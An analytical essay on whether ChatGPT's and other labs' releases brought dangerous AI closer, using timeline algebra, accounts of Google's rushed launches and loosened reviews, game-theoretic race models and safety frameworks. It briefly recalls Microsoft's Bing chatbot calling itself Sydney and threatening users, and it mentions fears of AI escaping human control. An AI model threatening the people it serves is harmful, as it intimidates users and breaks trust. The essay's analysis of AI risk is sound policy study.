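The post's defender replied that the graph was only meant to illustrate compounding, and gave an example about money. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment now, and this compounds at 20 percent a year, it will have become far more than $2 billion ten years later. It does grow to $12.4 billion, but the rest of the field's investment grows at the same rate. If the field started with $200 billion, the extra money put it 1 percent ahead, which is just under three weeks of growth. Ten years on, the field has $1,238 billion without the discovery and about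 $1,251 billion with it, so it is still 1 percent, or just under three weeks, ahead. The critic then made the general point with the exponential version of the equation above, dC/dt = kC, under which compounding does not increase the shift.

Another participant also noted that exponential growth doesn't produce the effect, but wondered whether hyperbolic growth might. A hyperbolic curve rises faster than any exponential and reaches infinity at a definite date. The simplest version is dC/dt = kC², which still has the form f(C), so the shift is again just the time the field would have needed to make the same gain. Hyperbolic growth does make an early gain save more time than a late one of the same percentage, because the field moves slowly at first. A 5 percent gain saves twice as much time if it comes when capability is half as high.

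The post's warning that small accelerations add up is more convincing. If a hundred people each bring dangerous AI three days closer, together they bring it about ten months closer, even though each person's contribution is tiny.

The post is also right that people can misjudge how long the field would have taken, since a useful trick doesn't always spread within weeks. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step. According to the post, a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about the trick for a few years before it became widely known, and labs then began training models to do it.

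But if the field would have found the same trick anyway, the lead eventually shrinks to whatever people built on the trick in the meantime. A participant in the replies gave an extreme case in which pressing a button instantly completes half of the research remaining before AGI, then stops all research until the world would have caught up. Capability jumps when the button is pressed, but AGI still arrives on the original date.

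ChatGPT's release was partly like this. It showed people what language models could already do, and GPT-4 would have shown them the same thing in March 2023. Its lasting effect on when dangerous AI arrives comes from what people did with the extra fifteen weeks and from any money or talent that GPT-4 would not have attracted.

### Whether the release date sets a minimum or a maximum

The same question came up that summer in an argument about Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, listed a successful and careful AI lab among the things that might reduce the risk. A commenter objected that such a lab pushes its competitors to hurry. Looking back over the previous nine months, the commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought dangerous AI three to five months closer, mostly because OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT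 and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without Anthropic.

Karnofsky thought it was a big leap to assume that releasing a product some months early makes transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did) arrive the same number of months early. The commenter replied that transformative AI would, if anything, be brought forward by more than that. An early release brings forward investment, demand for chips, the arrival of new talent and the point when AI begins to speed up AI research. If these effects all compound, releasing a product three months early makes transformative AI arrive at least three months early.

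Karnofsky asked what would have happened if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back but released GPT-4 on the same day. Research would have continued in the meantime, mostly at companies that already had enough money to work at nearly full speed. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and earned as much. If investment depends on how long the hype has been building, holding ChatGPT back would have delayed investment by the same few months. If it depends on how capable the technology visibly is, about as many investors would have arrived in March 2023 anyway, and ChatGPT's release date hardly matters. Karnofsky guessed that the truth lay somewhere in between. He added that policymakers would also have started paying attention later, which partly offsets the benefit of a delay.

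He also doubted that the shift could exceed the three months. Product launches and impressive demonstrations were almost bound to attract money and talent at some point before transformative AI, and it isn't clear how all of this happening three months earlier could make transformative AI arrive more than three months earlier.

A little algebra bears him out. Suppose that progress runs at pace r₁ until a product excites everyone and at the faster pace r₂ afterwards. If the product comes out N months early, the field spends N months at the faster pace that it would have spent at the slower one, and dangerous AI arrives earlier by

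N × (1 − r₁/r₂)

Releasing a product N months early always brings dangerous AI closer by less than N months. If excitement about the product makes progress 50 percent faster, releasing it three months early brings dangerous AI one month closer. The shift gets close to three months only if the field was making almost no progress before the release.

If the product or an equivalent would have come out N months later anyway, releasing it can make dangerous AI arrive at most N months earlier. For ChatGPT, the maximum is fifteen weeks if GPT-4 was the substitute, a little below the top of Habryka's range, and a year if the public would otherwise have waited a year for an equivalent. A shift of more than N months requires the release to bring in something that would never have arrived otherwise. Habryka's small chance of an enormous effect on the race is a possibility of this kind, but it needs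 its own evidence, and compounding doesn't provide that evidence.

The estimate for Anthropic has the same weakness. Even if Anthropic caused OpenAI to release its products three to five months early, a 50 percent rise in the pace of progress would make dangerous AI arrive only about four to seven weeks sooner. A participant in a later LessWrong discussion, *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, thought Anthropic did shorten timelines, "though not actually that much".

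Karnofsky isn't a neutral party, since he had joined Anthropic by the time Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. But in mid-2022 he was considerably more worried that a successful lab would speed everyone up, and he became less worried only after ChatGPT had come out and the acceleration had largely happened. On this view, a release that would do a good deal of harm in a quiet field can do very little in a crowded one.

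### What the record since 2022 can show

If ChatGPT permanently raised the pace of AI progress, even slightly, dangerous AI could arrive much more than fifteen weeks earlier. The figures for money, computing power and capability are a reasonable place to look for such a change.

Corporate investment in AI didn't jump immediately after ChatGPT's release. By Stanford HAI's count, it fell from $361 billion in 2021 to $253 billion in 2022 and $201 billion in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. It returned to $253 billion in 2024 and more than doubled to $582 billion in 2025. ChatGPT may still have raised investment in 2023, since rising interest rates were squeezing technology investment generally and the fall might have been steeper without it. The 2025 increase can't simply be attributed to ChatGPT either, because by then investors had seen two more years of new models and fast-growing revenue.

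Spending on data centres has risen more steadily. In remarks reported by CIO Dive, the analyst John Dinsdale said growth had been particularly strong since ChatGPT launched "and AI fever took hold". Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the big cloud companies' spending in the first quarter of 2026 was still on a trend that would reach $770 billion for the year. But that trend starts with GPT-4's release, so it can't be used to check whether spending was already rising before then. The figures for the world's stock of AI computing power, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, have the same limitation.

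There is better evidence of a change in capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' scores on many tests into a single scale. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that, according to Epoch AI. METR measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take a person. Growth in that length sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. When Epoch AI tested four such measures of capability, three showed strong evidence of acceleration.

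The index sped up about seventeen months after ChatGPT's release, which is roughly how long it might take to raise money, install chips and train a new generation of models. It also sped up around the time labs began using reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI considers these models the likely explanation, but the timing fits only roughly, because OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, five months after the index sped up.

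Even if reasoning models caused the acceleration, ChatGPT might have helped fund them, or OpenAI might have developed them on the same schedule with the money it already had. The break in the trend shows when progress sped up but not why, and many things were changing in AI in early 2024. Epoch AI also warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, so there is hardly any reliable data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to show whether the trend changed then. A point on the index isn't a fixed amount of progress towards danger either, so a rise from 8 points a year to 15 may not mean that dangerous AI is approaching nearly twice as fast.

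The possible answers vary widely. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI arrives five years after April 2024 and that the index rises by 15 points a year throughout. If ChatGPT caused none of the acceleration, it didn't make dangerous AI arrive any earlier through this route. If it caused a tenth of the extra 7 points a year, and nothing else would have replaced its contribution, dangerous AI arrives about thirteen weeks earlier. If it caused half, again with no replacement, dangerous AI arrives about eighteen months earlier. If ChatGPT only brought forward by six months an acceleration that was coming anyway, the formula above gives a shift of twelve weeks.

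To choose between these possibilities, a researcher would want to compare the AI industry with one that never heard about ChatGPT, but every lab in the world learned of the release within days. For the few months between ChatGPT and GPT-4, an estimate of several weeks is easier to defend than one of several months. The case for a much longer shift depends on whether the release permanently changed how rival companies behaved.

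## How a release changes what rivals do

People who call a release "bad for race dynamics" may mean several things. A rival may ship its own product sooner, test it less, or move staff and computing power from safety work to making models more capable. A company that wasn't building frontier models may start. If Google only releases an existing model three months early, that alone doesn't bring dangerous AI closer. If it cuts testing, dangerous AI may arrive on the same date with a higher chance of catastrophe. Moving researchers out of safety work does harm even in a year with no releases. A new competitor adds pressure for as long as it stays in business, so drawing one in is the most likely way for a single release to permanently change the pace of development.

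### Where three saved months would come from

The most useful attempt to separate these effects was a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Anthropic's release of Claude 3 in March 2024. The strongest Claude 3 model matched or beat GPT-4 on many tests, and people worried about AI risk argued over whether Anthropic should have released the models. The post took up the complaint about race dynamics. It supposed that OpenAI would respond by releasing its next model three months early, and asked how OpenAI would gain that time.

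OpenAI could shorten the model's initial training, the later training that shapes its behaviour, the testing for dangerous abilities, or the product work and user trials. The model would need to beat Claude 3, so OpenAI was unlikely to cut either kind of training and more likely to shorten the testing or product work.

The author was not very worried about hasty testing of GPT-5, a model few people expected to cause a catastrophe. The author worried more that OpenAI would get into the habit and test GPT-6 and later models just as quickly, until it released a dangerous model that slower testing would have caught. But hasty testing of GPT-5 might also persuade OpenAI to test the next model more thoroughly, if it led to an embarrassment like the one in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot called itself Sydney and threatened some of its users.

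The author thought OpenAI couldn't easily turn alignment researchers into capabilities researchers, because their skills and motives differ. OpenAI had also promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, and the author thought outsiders would have heard if the company had taken it back. The author worried more about future hiring and computing power, because OpenAI might give more of both to safety if it had a larger lead. OpenAI could also take people from commercial projects, such as its video generator, Sora, without reducing its safety work.

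The author concluded that Claude 3 probably wouldn't hasten OpenAI's releases, since Claude 3 was only slightly ahead of a model OpenAI had released a year earlier. At worst, ideas leaking from Claude 3 might bring dangerous AI three months closer. The author also believed that Anthropic's place near the frontier had already pushed OpenAI towards more alignment research and firmer safety commitments, and that more money for Anthropic would pay for more safety work. Overall, the release was probably not harmful.

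Later events undercut the reassurance about staff. OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead it, said on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Claude 3 probably didn't cause the shortage, since he described a problem that had lasted for months. But outsiders evidently could not count on hearing about such a shortage while it was happening.

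The question about the three months also leaves out ways to save time without cutting anything. A rival that raises more money can buy more chips and finish the same training sooner. The favourable verdict depends on Anthropic's safety research being good, as the author acknowledged. Anyone who thinks the research gives the industry false confidence will count its influence on OpenAI as a harm.

However, the post accounted for the pressure rivals would have faced without Claude 3. Google had published results for its Gemini Ultra model before Claude 3 came out, so Claude 3 was responsible only for whatever pressure it added.

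OpenAI's later behaviour somewhat supports the idea that a lab can take time from its commercial work. After Google gained ground with Gemini 3 in late 2025, OpenAI declared a "code red" and delayed some commercial projects, according to The Information's *OpenAI Pivots to Counter Gemini 3*. OpenAI soon released GPT-5.2. A commentator for Built In complained that user safety wasn't "in the equation", but offered no evidence about how OpenAI had tested the model.

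A release can also make a rival less careful without speeding it up. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a model roughly as good as GPT-3.5 that anyone could download and fine-tune, or train further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. A few weeks later OpenAI let its customers fine-tune GPT-3.5. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #20* suggested that Meta may have prompted this decision, because anyone who wanted to misuse a fine-tuned model could now use Llama 2. Whatever OpenAI's reason was, withholding fine-tuning would no longer have prevented such misuse.

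### What Google did after ChatGPT

There is much more evidence of Google's reaction to ChatGPT. Sundar Pichai declared a "code red" in December 2022 and called in the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had spent little time at the company since 2019. Drawing on an internal slide presentation, a New York Times report that Deccan Herald reprinted in January 2023 described plans to unveil more than 20 products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. A council of senior executives met to discuss the company's AI plans less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out.

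According to the slides, Google would also set up a "green lane" to get products through its fairness and ethics reviews faster, let some teams review their own work, and "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for the search chatbot, but Google set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to curb problems such as hateful or dangerous output without necessarily preventing them.

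The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) reported that Meta employees had also circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that its BlenderBot chatbot had bored the public "because it was made safe". A rival could easily conclude from ChatGPT's success that its own caution had lost it an audience, which is a worse lesson than learning that people like chatbots.

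Google released Bard in March 2023, and the decision to do so under lower standards made some employees uneasy, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. The same article reports that Google tightened limits on what its researchers could publish, and that senior staff repeatedly reviewed some papers on language models. These limits may have slowed the race a little, since OpenAI had built its models on research Google had published, and other labs would now get less of it. Outside safety researchers would also get less.

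In April Google merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Pichai wrote on Google's blog that putting the talent into one team with Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" and help the company build its systems "more safely and responsibly". *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as the latest move to avoid falling behind. The merger probably affected the pace of research more than Bard did, because it changed who built Google's next model, while Bard only gave the public access to an existing one.

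*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), discusses costly signals, which are promises or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down. The report describes the long account of risks that OpenAI published with GPT-4 as a sign of good intentions, but argues that ChatGPT overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be an inconspicuous research preview, yet competitors responded by trying to speed up or get around their own safety reviews. According to the report, this closely resembled the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

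Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time. Axios (2023) noted press reports that the paper had caused tension between the board and Sam Altman, the chief executive, before the board dismissed him that November. He soon returned. Toner was well placed to judge OpenAI's conduct, but she was also involved in the dispute about it.

These reports show clearly that Google rushed its products and accepted more risk in releasing them. They show less about whether Google diverted resources from research into catastrophic risks. The fairness and ethics reviews mostly covered bias, false information and offensive output, and releasing a 2023 chatbot after too lax a review was not going to cause human extinction. The looser reviews matter for existential risk if the same practices carry over to the release of much more capable models.

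New companies also entered the field. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and it later built one of the world's largest AI data centres. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* calls xAI an unimportant competitor by 2026, so short of key staff that it was handing the data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic. A weak entrant can therefore still speed up frontier AI development by building something that a stronger lab ends up using. But Musk had helped found OpenAI in 2015 and had quarrelled with it, so he might well have started a competitor even if ChatGPT had not succeeded.

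### What formal models of a race predict

Google's reaction fits a simple model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

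Suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both set safety at 0.50, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety to 0.49 becomes one percentage point more likely to win, which raises its expected utility by 0.01 × 0.50. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by one percentage point, which lowers its expected utility by 0.50 × 0.01. The gain and the loss are equal, so neither team has a reason to change. In general, two teams each choose *s* = μ/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1. In this example, the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

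Now suppose everyone's capability becomes public, and one team leads by Δ. To overtake it, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower will cut corners if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *es* > Δ

To stay ahead, the leader can set its safety level no higher than Δ/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller, where Δ is the size of its lead. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.4, the highest safety level it can choose is 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.1, the chance rises to 90 percent.

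Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have, with μ and *e* still equal to 1, gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% |
| Only their own | 67% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 75% |

Before a release, a lab knows more about its own capability than about its rivals', so the middle row is the most realistic starting point. With *e* = 1, a leader with capability 0.8 that knows nothing about its rival sets safety at 0.8/(1 + *e*), or 0.4. If a release reveals that the rival is at 0.6, the lead is 0.2, and the leader cuts its safety to 0.2. If the release reveals that the rival is at 0.1, the leader can raise its safety to 0.7.

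With two teams, these cases cancel out on average, so the last two rows of the table are the same. The effect of a particular release depends on how close the rival turns out to be. In this example, disclosure makes the race more dangerous if the rival has more than half the leader's capability. Google and OpenAI had fairly similar systems in 2022, so under this model disclosure would have made their race more dangerous.

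But the labs learned more about demand than about capability from ChatGPT. Google had its own chatbot and could already try OpenAI's models, but it had not known how many people would want a chatbot, or how soon one might threaten its search business. In the model this resembles a rise in *e*, because Google now stood to lose more if OpenAI won. A leader with capability 0.8 and no knowledge of its rival sets safety at 0.53 when *e* is 0.5, and at 0.4 when *e* is 1. A popular product can therefore lead labs to reduce safety even if it reveals nothing about who is ahead.

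Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that even a tiny advantage guarantees victory and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, relaxed both assumptions. In their model, revealing capabilities calms rivals who discover they are far apart, but makes the race more dangerous if they discover they are close. When a small lead almost guarantees victory, making capabilities public is more dangerous than letting each team know only its own. When luck matters more, the calming effect is stronger and disclosure usually makes the race safer.

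A lead in the chatbot business has not been that decisive so far. Jerry Tworek, who had recently left as OpenAI's vice president of research, said in January 2026 that OpenAI had fumbled its lead over Google (*OpenAI's recently departed VP of research calls Google's comeback 'OpenAI's fumble'*, 2026). A lead might be worth far more shortly before dangerous AI arrives, if the leading lab could use its own models to extend it. In that case, a disclosure that might have been harmless in 2022 could be dangerous later.

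In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how the number of companies in the race affects its outcome. In their model, each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the company down. When more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

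When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, the companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. If a rival causes a catastrophe, a company that stayed out suffers along with everyone else, so it may as well try to win. Dziuda gave this explanation to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. The school's account suggests this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it.

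Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that both this model and Armstrong's are static, meaning that each company decides only once. In the Chicago model, a release therefore can't lead a company to change its decision in response to its rivals. The model does cover the companies and money that a release attracts. New entrants make the race more dangerous if they divide up the existing resources. Extra money for each company always brings AGI closer, but it makes a catastrophe less likely if there are few enough companies, because they spend part of it on safety. ChatGPT attracted both companies and money, so in this model it could have raised or lowered the risk of catastrophe overall.

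According to the Chicago economists, a visible commitment to caution should also lead rivals to slow down. But in the three-lab model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when one lab adopts the slower pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way. Rushing out a product could do some damage in the same way, by showing competitors that a lab doesn't intend to wait.

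In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies watch each other and continuously adjust their speed. Both lose all their future profits if a disaster happens, and the risk grows as AI gets further ahead of safety. They race when the risk is low enough, but when it is high they can hold back without a government requiring it. At intermediate levels, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs can depend on what each company expects the other to do.

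In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that can hide its progress for a while is more tempted to cheat, because it can build up a large lead before its rival responds. Prompt disclosure helps the companies cooperate, because each can punish a rival that speeds up and reward one that holds back. In Armstrong's model, disclosure can instead make companies rush, because they can respond only by cutting corners in the hope of winning. In late 2022 OpenAI had shown no restraint for Google to reward, and Google treated ChatGPT as a reason to hurry.

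### Whether a lab can start a race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that competition can also improve safety. He restated the argument in an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed ways the company seemed to contradict its own warnings. Amodei wrote that by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, "we can raise the bar for the entire industry" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He calls this a race to the top and says it works far better when the company setting the example is at the frontier.

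As evidence, he listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money. The company had supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI safety, when regulation was unpopular, put strict biological safeguards on its models, backed export controls and delayed a model called Mythos. Calvin objected to Anthropic's purchases of computing power and its use of Claude to speed up AI research. He also objected to the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped a promise to slow down or stop, whatever rivals did, if Anthropic couldn't show the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended that change as necessary flexibility.

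Most of Amodei's examples show that Anthropic made sacrifices, not that its rivals became safer. SB 53 is different because it binds other companies whether or not they admire Anthropic. But it does so through enforcement, and it would bind them equally if the company that lobbied for it were in second place.

The spread of safety frameworks is a better test, because rivals adopted them after Anthropic did. These documents set out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By then, sixteen companies had said they would have similar frameworks in place by the 2025 AI summit in France, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

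The order of events is consistent with others copying Anthropic, but they also had other reasons. The evaluation group METR had been developing and promoting the same kind of policy and, according to the Claude 3 post, may have influenced OpenAI directly. The British government asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. There it announced a permanent institute to test frontier models, which Anthropic called the first significant government initiative of its kind. The sixteen companies then made their pledge at a second government summit, in Seoul.

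OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have published some kind of safety policy by 2024 even without Anthropic, because a government was asking for one and METR had a design ready. The summits seem to have mattered even more for the smaller companies' pledges. Anthropic probably made the policies appear sooner and in more detail, since it is easier to ask a company for something a competitor already has. That is a real counterfactual impact, but much smaller than if Anthropic had caused the frameworks' entire spread.

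The timing also weakens the case for competing at the frontier. Anthropic published its policy when its best model was Claude 2, which was weaker than GPT-4, and OpenAI published its framework before Claude 3 came out. So Anthropic had this influence as a serious competitor that was somewhat behind, and the release of Claude 3 didn't contribute to it. A company with no competitive model might have had less influence, but the frameworks aren't evidence that a lab needs the best model to influence its rivals.

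A lab also has to keep following its framework when that becomes difficult. Anthropic used to say it would pause the development of a potentially dangerous model. In February 2026, Axios (2026) reported that the company would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. A rival's release can now remove a restraint on Anthropic under the company's own rules, even though the lab was meant to raise its rivals' standards.

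Competition may still improve some kinds of safety without anyone setting an example. Rinehart (2026) argued in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that pressure to release new models also gives companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. A chatbot that follows instructions is easier to sell than one that doesn't. But customers can reward only the behaviour they see. They have much less influence over how a model would act if it had a chance to escape human control, which is closer to what Pachocki and Critch fear.

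Even if better safety standards spread, they may not help enough if labs keep moving at the same speed. In Gan's model, labs racing at full speed with 5 percent of their computing power devoted to safety face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Raising the safety share to 25 percent at every lab cuts this to 54 percent, while a shared limit on the pace of research cuts it to 4 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption borrowed from an illustrative scenario, so none of these figures is a forecast. But the comparison suggests that a lab that raises safety standards while speeding up the race may do more harm than good.

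### Whether the race was "definitely" OpenAI's doing

An anonymous objector to Critch argued that the race was "definitely" a counterfactual impact of OpenAI's release, and that the public scare "plausibly" was not. But only GPT-4 was missing from the counterfactual story, and Google had declared its code red, planned the green lane and announced Bard before GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 can't have caused those winter decisions, though it may have added to the pressure behind the April merger.

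ChatGPT is a much better candidate. Google's executives were responding to it by name within two weeks, and the faster reviews and lower standards look like departures from the company's earlier behavior. That makes them downstream effects, but they count as counterfactual impact only if Google would probably have stayed cautious without ChatGPT.

Google was already changing in some respects before ChatGPT came out. It had opened a limited version of LaMDA to the public in August 2022. It had also planned a full release for the end of that year, according to Blake Lemoine, the engineer who believed the model was sentient, but Google dismissed him in July, so he could not have known whether the plan survived the autumn. Several of the products that Google's executives reviewed in December were due to appear the following May, and the company could hardly have invented the whole line in two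 weeks. Researchers had also left Google to found Character.AI, Cohere, Adept and Inflection before ChatGPT existed, partly because they were tired of waiting. Together with the similar systems inside the big labs, this suggests that some sort of race to sell chatbots would have begun in 2023 even if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT that November.

It is harder to argue that companies would have raced in the same way without ChatGPT. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team before the company fired her, told reporters that Google had been slow because it lacked a business reason to risk its reputation. ChatGPT gave it one by threatening its main business. If Google had moved first, it would have faced no such threat and might have released a more cautious product under its ordinary reviews. Its rivals would then have been competing with a restrained LaMDA instead of a popular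 ChatGPT. But a dull LaMDA might have failed as BlenderBot did, and a bolder start-up might have set off the same panic later.

GPT-4 is another reason to attribute less of this panic to ChatGPT. Microsoft was already preparing to put GPT-4 into Bing, and if that model had come out in March 2023 without ChatGPT before it, Google would probably have declared its code red that spring. ChatGPT would then have brought the rush forward by only a few months, unless it also led to something that would otherwise never have happened, such as a merger or the founding of a competitor.

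The race and the public alarm therefore need the same counterfactual test, and much of the evidence bears on both. A critic can't discount the alarm by assuming Google would have released a similar model anyway, then blame the lab for the race by assuming Google would have held back.

A release could still affect the race and the public alarm differently, but not obviously in the way the objection assumed. Engineers and investors could start racing because of GPT-3 and private demonstrations, and some had done so by 2022. Most of the public had never used a capable chatbot, and needed somebody to release one before they would become alarmed. On that evidence, the race was, if anything, more likely than the alarm to have happened anyway.

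## Whether the public alarm would have come anyway

Public alarm about AI followed within months of ChatGPT's release. If Google or another company would otherwise have released a similar chatbot later, the alarm would probably have come later too. The date of the alarm matters less than how long before dangerous AI it comes, because that is the time people have to act on it.

### How the lead time changes

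If a release brings the public alarm forward by *a* months and dangerous AI forward by *d* months, the lead time between them changes by *a* − *d*. As an invented example, suppose that without the release the alarm would come in November 2023 and dangerous AI ten years later. If the release brings the alarm forward to November 2022, *a* is 12, so lead time grows if *d* is less than 12 and shrinks if it is more.

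| | Alarm | Dangerous AI | Lead time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Nov 2023 | Nov 2033 | 120 months | |
| Release, *d* = 12 | Nov 2022 | Nov 2032 | 120 months | none |
| Release, *d* = 4 | Nov 2022 | July 2033 | 128 months | 8 months more |
| Release, *d* = 18 | Nov 2022 | May 2032 | 114 months | 6 months less |

The anonymous objector to Critch claims, in effect, that *a* equals *d*. The objector, quoted in the replies to *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, imagines a world without GPT-4 in which the scare "wasn't really any later relative to capabilities progress".

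For that to be exactly true, the labs would have to stand still until the public noticed them. Suppose a substitute would have come out N months later and set off both the same alarm and the same faster research. Then *a* is N. Dangerous AI moves by the smaller amount derived earlier, N × (1 − r₁/r₂), where r₁ is the pace of progress before the excitement and r₂ is the pace after it. Subtracting one from the other gives

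*a* − *d* = N × r₁/r₂

The extra warning is the time the labs would need, at the faster pace, to make the progress they would otherwise have made unnoticed during those N months. If GPT-4 was the substitute and the excitement made progress 50 percent faster, a head start of fifteen weeks gave the public ten weeks of extra warning. If the substitute was a year away, the public gained eight months.

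The gain disappears only if r₁ is zero, but OpenAI was active in the autumn of 2022 and already had GPT-4 working. The gain can become a loss if the release attracted a competitor or funding that the substitute would not have attracted, because *d* can then be larger than N.

The commenter who thought OpenAI had lost the world 3 to 7 years used two models to approach the same question, and admitted that both were too simple to be true. In the first, AGI arrives when computing power becomes cheap enough, whatever OpenAI does. An early chatbot then gives extra warning without bringing AGI forward, so *d* is zero. In the second, AGI arrives after a series of discoveries and increases in scale. A company that takes one step early brings forward all the later ones, so *a* and *d* are about equal. The commenter thought the real world was closer to the second model. That may be right about OpenAI's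 decision to build very large language models, but it is less persuasive about the decision to release ChatGPT, because OpenAI had already taken the technical step.

### Sudden and gradual notice

The formula assumes that a substitute would have alarmed people just as much. The commenter who thought Google and others were about six months behind wasn't sure of this. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4 came out in such quick succession that people felt things were moving fast. The commenter suggested that a slower series of releases might have had a "frogboiling effect", in which people got used to each improvement and never became alarmed. In that case *a* is much longer than six months, because it runs until something else shocks the public.

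This argument has a weakness as a defence of OpenAI. That winter's launches came in quick succession partly because companies were racing each other. If that speed alarmed the public, then some of the alarm came from the haste that critics blame OpenAI for, and a less hurried industry would have caused less alarm.

The argument is also in some tension with OpenAI's case for releasing models in steps. Sam Altman told Congress in May 2023 that "people and our institutions need time to update and adjust", according to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*. But people who adjust comfortably to each step may stop worrying about where the steps lead. ChatGPT doesn't settle which effect is stronger. Both sides can cite it, because it was a small technical advance on models that developers could already use but a huge change in what the public had seen.

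Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time of writing and disclosed this as a conflict of interest, thought the AI safety community, himself included, had been too pessimistic about the company's strategy of gradual release. He also thought that people who expected catastrophe had been far too gloomy about what governments might do.

Another participant in that discussion agreed that letting the public use the models had been valuable, but doubted that it had to happen gradually. OpenAI could have held ChatGPT back until GPT-4 was ready. This would have delayed Google DeepMind's acceleration by a few months and, in this person's view, would not have harmed the public awakening. Somebody replied that the awakening would have been delayed equally, because ChatGPT had caused it. If so, the public would have had less warning, because research would have continued at the slower pace without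 their knowledge during the fifteen weeks between the two releases.

Critch valued ChatGPT in large part for its faults, so one reader asked whether Microsoft deserved even more praise, since its Bing chatbot had behaved much worse. The reply was that Bing looked so rushed that its failures proved little, and that it is more worrying when a company tries hard to make its chatbot behave and still fails. This is plausible, but the person who suggested it admitted they hadn't asked any ordinary users.

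Holden Karnofsky gave a different reason for valuing an early alarm. Considering what would have happened if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, he suggested that regulation depends more purely on calendar time since the hype began than research does. A lab with more money can buy more chips and finish a training run sooner, but a legislature still has to hold hearings, write a bill, debate it and vote, and new laws usually give companies time to prepare.

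The value of lead time therefore depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives. California enacted SB 53, its frontier AI safety law, 34 months after ChatGPT came out. If a law takes 34 months from the alarm and dangerous AI takes 30, the law comes four months too late. A release that adds five months of lead time would then get the law in place in time. The same five months would matter much less if dangerous AI were twenty years away.

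Karnofsky said this point should matter more to people who have high hopes for regulation. He had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president, as he disclosed in his October 2023 post *We're Not Ready*.

### Whether a later product would have done the same

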